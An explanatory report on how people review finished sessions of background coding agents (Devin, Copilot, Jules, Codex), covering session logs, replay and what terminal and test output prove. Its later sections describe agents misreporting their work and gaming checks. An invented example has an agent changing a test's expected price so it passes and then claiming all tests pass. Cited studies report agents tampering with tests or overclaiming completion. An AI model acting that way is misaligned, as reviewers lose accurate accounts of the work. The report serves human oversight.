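# Session logs and replay for reviewing background coding agents after they finish

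## What does a background coding agent leave behind when it finishes?

A background coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task on a remote machine without the user present. The user describes the task in ordinary language and returns later to changed code and some account of how the agent produced it. Another common name is asynchronous coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison adopted that term from Google in August 2025, in *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*, because he finds "agent" by itself too vague.

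A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the last action, including any follow-up requests. The work record is everything the session leaves for a reviewer: a log of the agent's steps, the commands it ran, the changed code, a written description of the change, and sometimes screenshots or video. A programmer who uses an AI assistant inside an editor sees much of the work as it happens, but someone who assigns a task and returns an hour later has only the work record to go on, so it matters where each part of the record came from.

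### The four products

Cognition, an American start-up, announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 and made it generally available that December. According to Devin's documentation as of 30 November 2026, each session has a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser, all of which the user can view.

Google first showed Jules in December 2024. Google's launch note, *Jules is here* (2025), is dated 19 May 2025, and Korevec (2025) announced the public beta a day later in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*. Jules left beta on 6 August 2025, according to Google's *Changelog* (2025). Google announced in October 2026 that it would close Jules and merge it into its Antigravity platform, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026).

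OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) launched Codex as a research preview on 16 May 2025. The name is ambiguous because OpenAI also uses it for a tool that runs on the programmer's own computer and for a family of models. The remote version was called "Codex cloud" until the last days of December 2025, when the heading of its documentation changed to "Codex web", according to Willison's *Codex cloud is now called Codex web* (2025). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, uses "cloud tasks" for tasks that run on OpenAI's servers, wherever the user starts them, and "Codex web" for the web app, in a reply reproduced in Willison's *61 posts tagged “codex”* (2026). In June 2026, the first paragraph of OpenAI's *Codex web* still used the old name, under a heading with the new one.

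GitHub announced Copilot coding agent in May 2025. By May 2026, GitHub was calling it "Copilot cloud agent" in its documentation. "Copilot" alone is the older, broader brand, which also covers the assistant inside the editor.

### One bug, from assignment to pull request

OpenAI's launch post shows a small repair to a command that fails on special characters. The finished session contains a change titled "Fix /diff error with special characters", a test that tries quoted filenames, and a terminal window showing one passed test. The agent does a fair amount of work before that point, and most of it leaves a trace.

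The user starts by typing a request into a web page or pointing the agent at an issue, which is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requested features. From 26 June 2025 anyone could start a Jules task by adding the label "jules" to a GitHub issue, and in June 2026 OpenAI had users tag @codex for the same purpose. The request opens the session, but the agent often has other instructions too. Many projects keep a file named AGENTS.md with standing instructions for agents, such as which coding style to follow and which checks to run. Codex read these files from its launch and Jules from 20 June 2025. If the agent did something that wasn't in the prompt, a reviewer may find the reason in this file.

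Next the service sets up a machine and copies the project into it. Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that holds the files and the history of their changes. The history consists of commits, each a saved state of the files with an author, a date, a short message and a unique identifier. A branch is a named line of commits, which lets someone work beside the main version without disturbing it. According to OpenAI's undated page *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container (a sealed-off compartment on a server), copies in the repository at the chosen branch or commit, runs a setup script that installs what the project needs, and then applies the user's internet settings. The identifier of the starting commit fixes exactly which code the agent started from. No similar identifier fixes the rest of the machine, because the setup script has internet access and may fetch newer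 versions of outside software from one week to the next.

The agent then works on the task through tool calls, because its language model can only produce text. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next request. For the bug with the special characters, it might search for the failing command, open two files, reproduce the error and change a few lines, writing out its reasoning between steps.

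The session log is the stored sequence of messages, displayed reasoning and tool calls. The terminal log contains the commands and the text they printed. A timeline shows the session log on screen in chronological order, usually with some steps collapsed. Devin's November 2026 version of the timeline shows shell commands, code edits and browser activity in one view. In May 2026, GitHub promised to show users Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools it used. The Codex tool that runs on the programmer's own computer gives an idea of the raw data. It writes each session to a file, and Willison has built a viewer that shows the file as a chronological list of events, including tool calls and blocks of reasoning.

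In some sessions, the main agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent's steps add another stream of messages, which the reviewer may or may not see. Jules's critic, which Google added on 8 August 2025, is at least similar to a subagent. It reviews every proposed change before the session completes, and Jules revises the code in response, so the code the user finally sees may already be a second or third attempt.

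After editing the code, the agent runs the project's automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code known inputs and check the results. The terminal log records whether they pass. OpenAI's published standing instructions for the first Codex model require it to run every check named in AGENTS.md once it has made all its code changes, even if it has only changed documentation. For work on web pages, the agent may also leave images or video. From 7 August 2025, Jules could return a screenshot of the finished page, and Devin can submit screenshots and videos of its browser as proof of testing.

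Finally, the agent hands over its work as one or more commits, and the software uses these to compute the diff, the list of lines the session added, changed and removed. Codex's instructions forbid the model to alter existing commits, which protects the earlier history from careless rewriting. On GitHub, as of May 2026, every Copilot commit names Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author, and its message links to the session log.

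A background coding agent usually delivers its result as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes into the project, with a written description and a place for review. Whether the user has to do anything to open the pull request depends on the product and the date. At launch, Codex left its commits in its own environment until the user looked at them and chose to open a pull request, ask for revisions or copy the changes to a local machine. Jules users at first published a branch, and from 4 August 2025 they could open a pull request directly from the Jules interface.

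Willison searched GitHub on 1 October 2025 and found about 1.9 million pull requests from Codex, 247,000 from Copilot and 35,400 from Jules. People had merged 84 per cent of the Codex pull requests, 62 per cent of Copilot's and 79 per cent of those from Jules. These percentages don't rank the products by quality, because a product whose users inspect the result before opening a pull request will have fewer rejected. They also don't measure how closely anyone read the records of the agents' work before merging.

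### Machine-recorded and model-written parts

A reviewer who opens the finished session sees all this material together, often on one page. Software around the model records some of it automatically, and the model writes the rest the same way it writes any other text.

| Part of the work record | Where it comes from | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal log | Surrounding software | These commands ran and printed this text |
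| Diff | Software compares two states of the code; the model wrote the new lines | These lines changed |
| Commit author, date and signature | Agent service and code-hosting platform | This account made this commit |
| Screenshots and recordings | Software captures the image; the model usually picks the page and the moment | The screen looked like this at that point |
| Displayed reasoning and progress messages | Model, sometimes in shortened form | The model produced this account |
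| Final summary and pull-request description | Model | The model described the change this way |

When the summary and the terminal log disagree about what happened, the terminal log is better evidence. If the log for the bug shows a test command followed by "1 passed", a program ran and printed that line. The summary is text generated by the model, which can write that the fix works and all tests pass whether or not any test ran. The records made by software can also mislead, through gaps or cut-off output, but the software doesn't generate plausible accounts of tests that never ran.

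In the first Codex instructions, OpenAI told the model to link its claims to the software's record by adding citations to its final answer. Each citation points to lines in a file or to numbered lines in a particular chunk of terminal output, and the reader can open the passage in the interface. OpenAI described this as "verifiable evidence of its actions", which is fair if "verifiable" means only that the evidence can be checked. The software produces the terminal output, but the model writes the claim and chooses which lines to cite, and OpenAI told it only to make sure that the line numbers are correct and relevant. A citation therefore makes a claim quick to check, but somebody still has to check it. OpenAI also told the model to leave citations out of the body of the pull-request message, so a colleague who reads only the pull request sees the model's claims without the citations.

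The division is less clean than it looks in the table. In the example, the test for quoted filenames is part of the change. If the model wrote that test, the software's record that it passed is accurate but doesn't show whether the test checks the right thing. Similarly, a diff lists the changed lines reliably, but the model made every one of those changes. The machine-recorded layer establishes that certain events took place, not that they amount to a correct repair. OpenAI said at launch that it remained essential for users to review all of the agent's code by hand before using it.

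GitHub's phrase "internal monologue" deserves some caution for a related reason. The reader gets more text from the model, although the phrase suggests a view into the process that produced the code. In some products, that text is only a summary of the model's reasoning. It can be very useful for finding the step where a session went wrong, but as evidence that a step took place, it is only about as strong as the pull-request description.

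### Replay, running again, and when the review happens

Replay means viewing earlier states of a stored session without running anything again. In Devin's November 2026 interface, when the user clicks a command in the history, the view jumps to that point in the session and later commands turn grey. The user can return to the same point for as long as the record exists.

Giving the agent the same task a second time may well produce a different result. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the second session can take a different route starting with the first tool call. The machine may also differ, for the reason given earlier about setup scripts. Some products also carry information from one session to the next. Google's *Jules gains memory!* (2025) introduced a feature that saves a user's preferences and corrections during a task and uses them the next time a similar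 task comes up in that repository. With the feature on, a user who corrected Jules in the first session and then repeats the task is no longer running it under the same conditions. A clean second run is therefore weak evidence that the first was sound. Rerunning the tests on the first session's final commit is more informative, because at least the code stays the same.

Live watching means following a session while it runs, with the power to stop or redirect it, whereas later review means judging the session from its work record after it has ended. Both can use the same screen. As of May 2026, GitHub users can read session logs during and after a session, but they can steer the session only while it is running. Codex at launch did not fully fit either definition, because users could monitor progress in real time but OpenAI listed correcting the agent mid-task among the missing features.

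The design of these products pushes people towards reviewing work after it finishes. OpenAI said that Codex tasks typically took 1 to 30 minutes in May 2025, and it recommended assigning tasks to several agents at once. A user running six sessions can perhaps glance at each one, but will have to judge most of the work from what the agents leave behind.

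## How do the timelines and replays of the four products differ?

A reviewer returning to six finished sessions will probably open the timeline of whichever one looks odd. How fast they find the problem depends on interface details such as how much each step covers, which steps are collapsed at first and whether there is a search box.

Suppose the agent that repaired the command with the special characters first edited the wrong file, noticed, and undid the edit. The final diff shows neither edit, because they cancel out. A reviewer can find and read both in a log that only scrolls. With replay, the reviewer can also move to the moment between them and see the file in its mistaken state. A restore control returns the machine to that moment, so the agent can continue differently from there. A reviewer doesn't need to restore anything to judge the work, but restoring is a good way to find out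 whether one hint would have prevented the mistake.

### Devin

In September 2024, Devin had both replay and a restore control. According to Cognition's *Devin September '24 Product Update* (2024), users could drag along the session's timeline and click a "restore checkpoint" icon to roll back Devin's files and memory. Cognition recommended this when Devin had made good progress and then a mistake. The user could go back to before the mistake, then either let Devin try again with a hint or finish the job by hand. Cognition also suggested rolling back to test a change to a playbook, which is a reusable prompt for a common task. This tests the change better than rerunning the whole task, because both attempts start from the same files and memory.

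The same update introduced a work log in which each step had a grade of A, B or C, shown by a green, orange or red mark. The user could open a step to read Devin's own retrospective and see how long the step took. The marks help the user find problems that Devin noticed, but if Devin edited the wrong file and never realised, the step might well be green.

It is hard to confirm that the restore control still exists. *2026* (2026), Cognition's release notes for that year, does not mention it in any entry between 22 May and 16 November. Devin's product guide, as of 30 November, explains how to move around in a session but does not mention the control either. Cognition may have dropped it before May 2026 or kept it without documenting it, so a team that wants to rely on it should try it first.

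Two other controls let users continue or repeat a task, but neither restores an earlier state of the session. Since 9 October 2026, users have been able to resume a sleeping session for 14 days, down from 30, and it continues from its latest state. After the 14 days they can still read the history. Since 5 June, the first message in a session has also had a button that starts a new session with the same prompt. This runs the task again from the beginning, and the second run may go differently.

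Devin's release notes and product guide use different names for the same parts of the screen, mostly because the interface changed. Until late October 2026, a session had a Progress tab for the agent's steps and a Shell tab for its commands. On 26 October, Cognition merged them into a single Activity view. Two days later, it brought back the name Progress for a single tab in each session that contained the agent's task list. Clicking a task filtered the Activity stream to the work Devin had done for it. Since then, "Progress" has apparently been the tab and "Activity" the stream of events inside it. The guide still had a separate Shell at the end of November, so that part was at least a month out of date.

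The lag matters for replay because the clickable command history, which shows later commands in grey, comes from the guide's description of the Shell. Cognition's release notes don't cover what happened to this history in the merger. It may well have survived in the new stream, but the guide is the only evidence for that.

Each step in the Activity stream is one row, such as a shell command, a code edit or a browser action. The rows fold under the user message that Devin was responding to, which helps in sessions with several follow-up requests. The card for a shell command lists the files it edited. A long command is clipped until the reviewer clicks it, and if Devin chained several commands, the card shows the output of each one. Since 21 September, finished commands have also shown their running time. For the bug with the special characters, a reviewer could therefore see fairly quickly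 which command touched the wrong file and how long it ran.

Devin can delegate work to child sessions, which are full sessions of their own. Since August, the sidebar has shown them as a tree under the parent session, and since 6 November users have been able to keep them hidden until they expand the parent. A reviewer who reads only the parent's timeline may miss most of what happened if the children did most of the work.

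On paper, Devin has the best search of the four products. Its Activity stream has a search box and filters for event type. Since 16 November, the search has matched each word separately, so "test filename" also finds events with the words in reverse order. Since 9 October, Ctrl+F has also searched collapsed tool output. This makes collapsing much less of a problem for reviewers who know what to look for, but it doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent opened the wrong file.

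Filtering by task is convenient, but a reviewer who goes through the session task by task could miss an action that doesn't fit any task. Devin divides the work into tasks itself, and Cognition doesn't explain how the software assigns rows to them. It seems safer to use the filter to navigate and then read the unfiltered stream for anything important.

On 13 November, Cognition also changed what a user sees on opening a session. The workspace pane, which holds the tabs, now starts closed, and tabs no longer open on their own as Devin works. A narrow rail beside the chat lists what the session has produced, including pull requests, code changes, the plan and attachments. The chat still contains cards for commands and edits, but the results are now easier to reach than the searchable stream. This probably suits someone who wants to merge a small fix, but a reviewer who suspects a problem has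 to open the pane first. The app saves that choice separately for each session, so the pane starts closed again in the next one.

Devin's session recordings are videos of its screen that a user can play back. Since 26 October, the viewer for test recordings has opened on the video by default. The resolution doubled on 30 September, so the picture stays sharp when a user zooms in. Users can also ask for up to 60 frames a second, which helps when checking an animation. The video includes Devin's notes on which test case is running. But it shows only what was on the screen during the recording, so a user can't pause it and open a file that Devin never displayed.

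On 12 August, Cognition added side chats, which let a user ask questions from any point in a session. According to Devin's guide, a side chat has the session's context up to that point and is read-only, so it can't disturb the main work. A reviewer could start one just before the mistaken edit and ask why Devin chose that file. The guide doesn't indicate that a side chat also restores the files to their state at that point. Devin generates the answer when asked, so it deserves about as much trust as Devin's final summary, perhaps less if the code has changed since the session ended.

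### Copilot

Copilot's session log is simpler. As of May 2026, a user who clicked a session on GitHub's agents tab saw the log and an overview of the session's length and token usage, a measure of how much text the model had read and written. In its guide to tracking sessions, GitHub doesn't mention grouping the agent's "internal monologue" and tool calls by task, the way Devin does.

On 19 March 2026, GitHub added setup steps to Copilot's session log. The log now shows when Copilot starts and finishes copying the repository and, if the project uses one, starting the firewall that limits the agent's network access. A project can also define its own setup steps in a file, for example to install the software its tests need, and their output appears in the same log. Users previously had to look for this output in the more detailed logs of GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs.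 If the test for quoted filenames never ran because its test software failed to install, a reviewer can now see that failure in the session log, just above the agent's work.

The March update also collapsed subagent activity in the log by default. A status line shows what the subagent is doing, and the user can expand the block to see the full output. GitHub's example is a subagent that studies the existing code before Copilot changes anything. The status line gives the user a rough idea of progress while the session runs, but it is less useful afterwards, when a reviewer needs to know what the subagent found. If the subagent misidentified the file containing the bug, the cause of the later mistaken edit is inside the collapsed block. A reviewer who is puzzled by Copilot's first edit should probably expand that block before reading further.

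The same log is available in several places, but not all of them show it in full. In November 2025, GitHub brought session logs into Visual Studio Code so users could see why Copilot made its commits without opening a browser. By May 2026, users could also read the logs in Raycast, a launcher for Windows and Mac. The JetBrains and Eclipse editors listed the sessions and sent users to the browser for the details. GitHub's mobile app listed the resulting pull requests, with a filter for open and merged ones.

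There is also a command-line version, which was still a preview in May 2026. Running `gh agent-task view` with a pull request number and the `--log` option prints the session log, and adding `--follow` streams it while the agent works.

In the same guide, GitHub doesn't mention a search box or event filter for the log. Users can instead print the log from the command line, save it to a file and search it with any text tool. This works well for finding every mention of a filename, but it's a lot of work for someone who just wants to check a small pull request on the website.

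The guide describes no replay or restore control either. The closest feature is the list of commits, each of which saves the state of the code and links to the log. How useful this list is depends on how often Copilot commits. If Copilot edited the wrong file and undid the edit before its next commit, no commit contains the mistake, and the reviewer can only read about it in the log.

### Jules

With Jules, the reviewer could compare the timeline with a plan. As of July 2026, the user approved this plan before Jules began to change code, according to Google's *Reviewing code changes*. If the plan for the bug named one file and the log showed an edit to another, a reviewer who still remembered the plan could easily notice the discrepancy.

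Once the work began, the user saw an activity feed. Each step in the feed was something Jules had completed, with a description, any output or errors, and sometimes a question for the user. When Jules changed code, a small diff appeared at that point in the feed. A larger editor on the right showed all the changes together and listed only the files that Jules had modified or added. This arrangement suits our example because the mistaken edit and its reversal should each have had a small diff in the feed, in order, even though they cancelled out in the finished code.

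A summary at the end listed the files changed, the total running time, the number of lines added or changed, the branch name and the commit message. Most of these items are of very little help in judging whether the repair works. Google doesn't include test results among them, so a reviewer had to look for those in the feed. The same page doesn't mention searching or filtering the feed, or going back to an earlier state.

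Developers could get more out of Jules than the website displayed. A session's steps were also available through its API, the interface that lets other programs use the service. Google's *REST API* (26 January 2026) calls these steps activities and explains that they never change after they occur, a design known as event sourcing. Similarly, a bank keeps every deposit and withdrawal, so anyone with the full list can work out the balance on any past date by adding up the entries until then. Google told developers that they could likewise use the activities to reconstruct a session.

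That claim is fair if it refers to the order of the steps. A program could fetch the activities and display them one at a time as a basic replay. Showing the files at each moment is harder, because every activity would have to include the exact edit Jules made, and Google promised the full set of changes only for a session that had completed its task. The API supplied at least some of the material for replay, but Google left developers to build the player.

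The January update included a time filter that let a program fetch only the activities after a given timestamp, instead of downloading the whole session again every few seconds. This was more useful for following a running session than for reviewing a finished one, because the filter couldn't pick out all the failed commands, for example. A developer who wanted those would have to download everything and search it separately.

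The record mattered even more for sessions without a repository, another feature in the same update. Jules could start from only a prompt, on a temporary machine with several programming languages installed, and the user downloaded the files at the end. Such a session leaves no commits or pull request, so the activities are the only record of how the files were made. Because Google is closing Jules, anyone who may need that record later has reason to save a copy.

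### Codex

Codex is the hardest of the four to describe, because OpenAI's recent documentation has much more about starting cloud tasks than about reading them afterwards. The remote product's name has also changed again, and is "Codex Cloud" in OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* as of 22 November 2026. Users can start a task and continue it from a desktop computer, the web or a phone, and it keeps running while their computer is asleep. The article doesn't describe the page where users read the agent's steps.

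According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual* of June 2026, a session, which OpenAI calls a thread, is divided into turns. Each turn begins with a new request from the user and contains steps, which are individual model outputs and tool calls.

According to OpenAI's May 2026 overview, users can monitor a run's progress from a code editor and apply the changes to a local copy of the project afterwards. This confirms that there is some kind of live view, but not how much of it is collapsed by default or whether it has a search box.

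Descriptions of the Codex desktop app add some detail, but they may not all apply to cloud tasks because the app also runs tasks on the user's own machine. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex App Workspace*, describes a sidebar with the agent's plan, the files and web pages it has consulted, the files it has produced and a short summary. He considers this better than watching tool calls scroll past and recommends it for long sessions, including cloud ones. In *How do I show the live Codex task-progress view*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a more traditional live display of the elapsed time, current activity and commands, and says they couldn't find it in the unified ChatGPT app. The task was running in the desktop app, so the post is weak evidence about cloud tasks, but it suggests that what users see depends on which OpenAI program they have open.

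After a run, Codex web emphasizes the diff. In the early notes *openai codex web*, ndurner reported that a finished task ended in a view of the changes. The service removed the temporary machine after each task. A restore control would have needed a saved copy of that machine or a way to rebuild it, and the notes mention neither.

The desktop app lets users choose whether its review pane shows all changes on the branch, only the uncommitted ones, or only those from the last turn, according to OpenAI. After a follow-up request, the last-turn view separates the new edits from those the reviewer has already read. It still wouldn't show our mistaken edit if the agent made and undid it within one turn. The pane also includes changes the user made by hand. Although the app has a cloud mode, OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes the diff pane for code on the user's own computer.

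Record & Replay, a feature of the desktop app for Mac, records the user demonstrating a procedure and turns it into a skill that Codex can repeat. Despite its name, it does not replay finished sessions.

### True replay or a scrollable log

| Product and date | Search and filters in the log | Looking at an earlier moment | Restoring an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, November 2026 | Text search; filters by event type and by task | Clickable command history, according to the product guide; video of some tests | Available in September 2024; no mention in the 2026 release notes from May to November |
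| Copilot, May 2026 | None in GitHub's guide; users can save the command-line log and search it | Scrolling; the code only as it was at each commit | None in GitHub's guide |
| Jules, July 2026 | A filter by time, through the API | Scrolling; activities from which a developer could build a replay | None in Google's guide |
| Codex, November 2026 | None in OpenAI's help article | Changes from the last turn, for local projects | None in OpenAI's help article |

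On this evidence, only Devin offers replay as a finished feature. Copilot and Codex offer a scrollable log, while Jules had a scrollable feed on its website and the beginnings of a replay in its API.

In Devin, a reviewer who clicks the command before the mistaken edit goes back to that point in the session, but Cognition doesn't specify whether the editor then shows the file as it was at the time. If it doesn't, the reviewer has a well-organised terminal history to move through but must work out the state of the file from the edits, much as a Copilot user would.

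## What do terminal logs and test output prove?

A complete terminal log entry contains the command, the working directory (the folder where the command ran), the printed output, the exit code and the time. The exit code is a number a program returns when it finishes. Zero means success, and a test program normally returns another number if any test fails.

A terminal log is harder to interpret if it leaves out the working directory or the exit code. A test command may run every test from a project's top folder but only a few from a subfolder. Exit codes help when the output is short, and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that agents often print only summary lines. But if the agent shortens the output by piping it through a second program, the shell normally records that program's exit code, which can be zero even if half the tests failed.

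Google describes its records most precisely. *Activities*, an undated page on the Jules API, describes a record that contains a command, its output and its exit code, inside a timestamped activity. A developer who has downloaded a whole session can therefore find every failed command with a few lines of code. Google's example is `npm test`, with 42 passing tests and exit code 0. The command's name doesn't show what ran, because `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings file defines as its tests. A careful reader would also check whether the agent had changed that file.

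According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, as of November 2026, Copilot can run tests and linters (programs that look for likely mistakes in code) before it hands over its changes. A reviewer has to check the session log to see whether it ran them in a given session. If that log doesn't explain why a command failed, the next place to look is the verbose logs in GitHub Actions.

| Product and date of the description | Command and output | Exit code | Time | Working directory |
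|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, November 2026 | Every command, with a preview of its output | Not mentioned | Place in the session; running time | Not mentioned |
| Copilot, November 2026 | Tools used; more detail in GitHub Actions | Not mentioned | Length of the whole session | Not mentioned |
| Jules API, undated | Both | Yes | Yes, for each activity | Not in Google's example |
| Codex, May 2025 | Output in numbered lines | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

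### How Codex cites its evidence

When Codex launched, its closing message included citations to the terminal log, so a reader could check a claim without reading the whole log. In OpenAI's example, the model puts a marker directly after the claim that the test for quoted filenames passed. The marker gives the identifier of a chunk of terminal output and a line number. The reader opens the citation and compares that line with the claim.

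OpenAI instructed the model to prefer file citations and to cite the terminal only when the output was directly relevant to the claim, as with test results. When the task was to create a pull request, the final message had file citations in its summary and terminal citations in a separate testing section. OpenAI also barred the model from citing blank lines or the changes and comments in earlier pull requests. The ban on old comments is sensible because it stops the model from using one claim about the code as evidence for another.

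OpenAI trained Codex to cite terminal logs and test output, as well as instructing it to, according to an addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025). It also trained the model to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Good programmers do the same, but it means that a finished session will usually contain a passing run to cite, whatever happened before it. Reviewers can often learn more from the steps between the last failure and the first pass than from the pass itself.

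These instructions are for codex-1, the model that powered the cloud agent at its launch in May 2025. Newer sessions may follow different citation rules or have no citations.

### An invented example: 12 tests out of 340

The following session is invented. A shop's website shows some discounted prices wrongly, and the user asks an agent to fix the rounding. The agent's closing message is "Fixed the rounding of discounted prices. All tests pass." A citation after the second sentence opens a line of terminal output that reads "12 passed". The project has 340 tests, and this is the end of the log:

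| Time | Action | Output | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Run the tests in `test_discounts.py` | 11 passed, 1 failed: expected 17.99, got 18.00 | 1 |
| 14:04 | Edit `test_discounts.py`: change the expected price from 17.99 to 18.00 | None | None |
| 14:05 | Run the tests in `test_discounts.py` | 12 passed | 0 |
| 14:06 | Commit the changes | 2 files changed | 0 |

The citation supports the claim that 12 tests in one file passed at 14:05. The log shows no edit between that run and the commit, so the reader can extend the claim to the committed code. "All 12 discount tests pass" would have been true, but the citation doesn't support "All tests pass" because the other 328 tests never ran. One of them might check invoices that use the same rounding function.

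It is harder to tell whether the agent fixed the rounding. Ten per cent off 19.99 is 17.991. If the shop rounds to the nearest cent, the old test was right and the agent changed it to fit a bug. If the user had asked for prices in steps of five cents, 18.00 is correct and the old test was out of date. The terminal log would look the same in both cases, so the reader has to check the request. *FrogNano* (2026), a study of how to train a small coding agent, makes a similar distinction in its codebook for spotting cheating, which allows an agent to change a test to match behaviour that the task is meant to introduce.

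A reader who only follows the citation will miss the edited test, because the cited line comes from the run after the edit. The edit appears in the diff. To check the rest, the reviewer can run all 340 tests on the final commit. As of November 2026, Devin users can do this on the agent's own machine, because anyone who takes over a session has full access to the terminal, according to Devin's guide.

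The invented agent read its test result correctly but claimed too much. Gao (2026) measured something similar in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, giving two models records of 16 checks, some complete and some with parts missing, and asking for a verdict, the facts behind it and how far it applied. The models returned 122 of 128 possible verdicts, all correct, but 16 of those answers misreported facts about the run and another 11 claimed more than the record allowed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which agents inferred a wider result from a finished step or a restricted check. In one session, two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, although its code still skipped some of the database tables it was meant to handle.

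### Did the tests run on the final code?

A passing run is evidence about the code at the time of the run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore counted a claim of verification as supported only if a relevant check ran after the last change to the source code. It compared two versions of an agent and found unsupported claims in 22 of 510 runs for one and 32 of 510 for the other. These counts are rough because an AI assistant judged the records, with no independent human check. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

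This is one of the easier problems to find in a log, because the reader only has to look for edits after the last test run. How much those edits matter depends on the agent. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, and scored the code after each command with tests the agent never sees. After the first pass, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands, mostly for more tests and cleanup. It then submitted the code unchanged in 80 to 87 per cent of these runs inside mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program. It changed the code after a pass much more often inside the more elaborate SWE-agent. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more solutions than they repaired.

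A test command can also stop before running any tests. In one of Gao's sessions, the small open model Devstral was repairing Django, a framework for building websites, and introduced an error into a function that the test program needed to start. Both requested test runs ended without a result, but the agent still claimed a fix. When Gao started the test program with the original function and switched to Devstral's version just before the tests, the tests ran and failed. The number of tests that ran is therefore a better quick check than the absence of reported failures.

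### Weak, skipped and self-written tests

A weak test passes even when the code is broken. Mutation testing can find weak tests by breaking the code on purpose and running the tests again. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this with tests written by agents. In one task, the benchmark replaced a whole mail-handling function in the document manager paperless-ngx with a single line that always returns zero. GPT-5.4's test covered the case where the program has already seen every message, for which the right answer is zero anyway, so all three of its checks still passed. *SWE Atlas* found a pattern of agents writing many tests with weak checks. The codebook in *FrogNano* lists even weaker checks, such as checking that a value equals itself.

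A new test is much more convincing if the log shows it failing on the old code and then passing on the new code. But Gao found another Django bug where even this wasn't enough. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it out, and a flush command sends it at once. In Django, flushing one kind of output had no effect. The official test wrote some text, flushed, wrote again and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. Qwen3-Coder, another small open model, made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command itself broken, while Devstral repaired the command. The test failed on the old code and passed on both models' changes. Gao distinguished them by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before the flush command, which made Qwen3-Coder's version fail. This example covers one bug and two small models, and Gao doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

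Skipped tests are easier to overlook than failed ones. In pytest, a widely used test program for Python, a run that skips every test still returns exit code 0, and only the word "skipped" in the output shows what happened. An agent could therefore get a clean result by marking difficult tests as ones to skip, though this doesn't seem to be common in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found no added skip markers in 504 steps by four coding agents. It also found no case where the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed. In all 288 steps where the study's software could read the tool calls, the agent had run the test suite before its final message. The agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps because the task asked for new tests, so an edited test file is not suspicious by itself.

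*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed existing benchmark tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. An agent can pass such a test only by ignoring the description or tampering with the test. Some models edited the tests. Others used operator overloading, redefining what a symbol such as "equals" does in a program. A reviewer could easily miss this because the test file remains untouched.

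Even an honest and thorough test may be wrong if the agent wrote it. An agent that misreads a request can put the same misreading into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 239 cases where an agent started from sound code, tested every stated requirement and passed those tests, but still failed hidden tests. In just over half, the agent had the logic wrong or had misread the specification. About another quarter came from missed cases or partial implementations.

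### How much a pass tells the reader

*FeatureArc* is also the best recent measurement of how well an agent's own test results predict whether its work is right. The researchers gave 10 agents, most of them built on current commercial models, 73 features to develop in 263 stages. Each agent continued from its own earlier code and never saw the hidden tests. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7 per cent of stages when the agent's last test run had passed, and in 45.2 per cent when it had failed. The last run was almost no guide for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, whose new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 68.6 per cent of stages after a passing run and 68.1 per cent after a failing one.

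That finding may not apply directly to a single bug fix, because much of the trouble came from earlier mistakes that the agents never noticed. After a failed stage, 75.5 per cent of passing self-tests were misleading, compared with 28.7 per cent after a successful one. The rate for a short session on a sound project is probably closer to the lower figure, which is still more than one in four.

The way agents treat failing tests also helps explain the small gap between passes and failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failure, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or older than it. They can be right about this, but they checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321 cases. Such a dismissal may hide a real problem. In at least 43 of the 300 cases that *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* counts as misses, the agent's own output had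 named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test was still a failure, so a reviewer could have found the evidence in the terminal log.

Hidden tests are also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real pull requests can reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. This objection is weaker against *FeatureArc*, whose first author examined 60 of the misleading passes and each time found the failed expectation in the specifications or the existing code.

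Hidden tests can also be too lenient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches (proposed code changes) that the original tests had wrongly passed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-generated contributions to see whether they would accept them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the share may well be different now. A rejected contribution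 may contain no bug, and no terminal log would have shown whether the maintainers wanted the change in that form.

### The agent's machine and the real one

Code can pass a test on the agent's machine and still fail where people use it. At launch, Codex had no internet access while it worked, although users could turn access on from June 2025. Without internet access, a test that needs an outside payment service must either fail or use a stand-in. A pass with a stand-in shows only that the code works with the stand-in.

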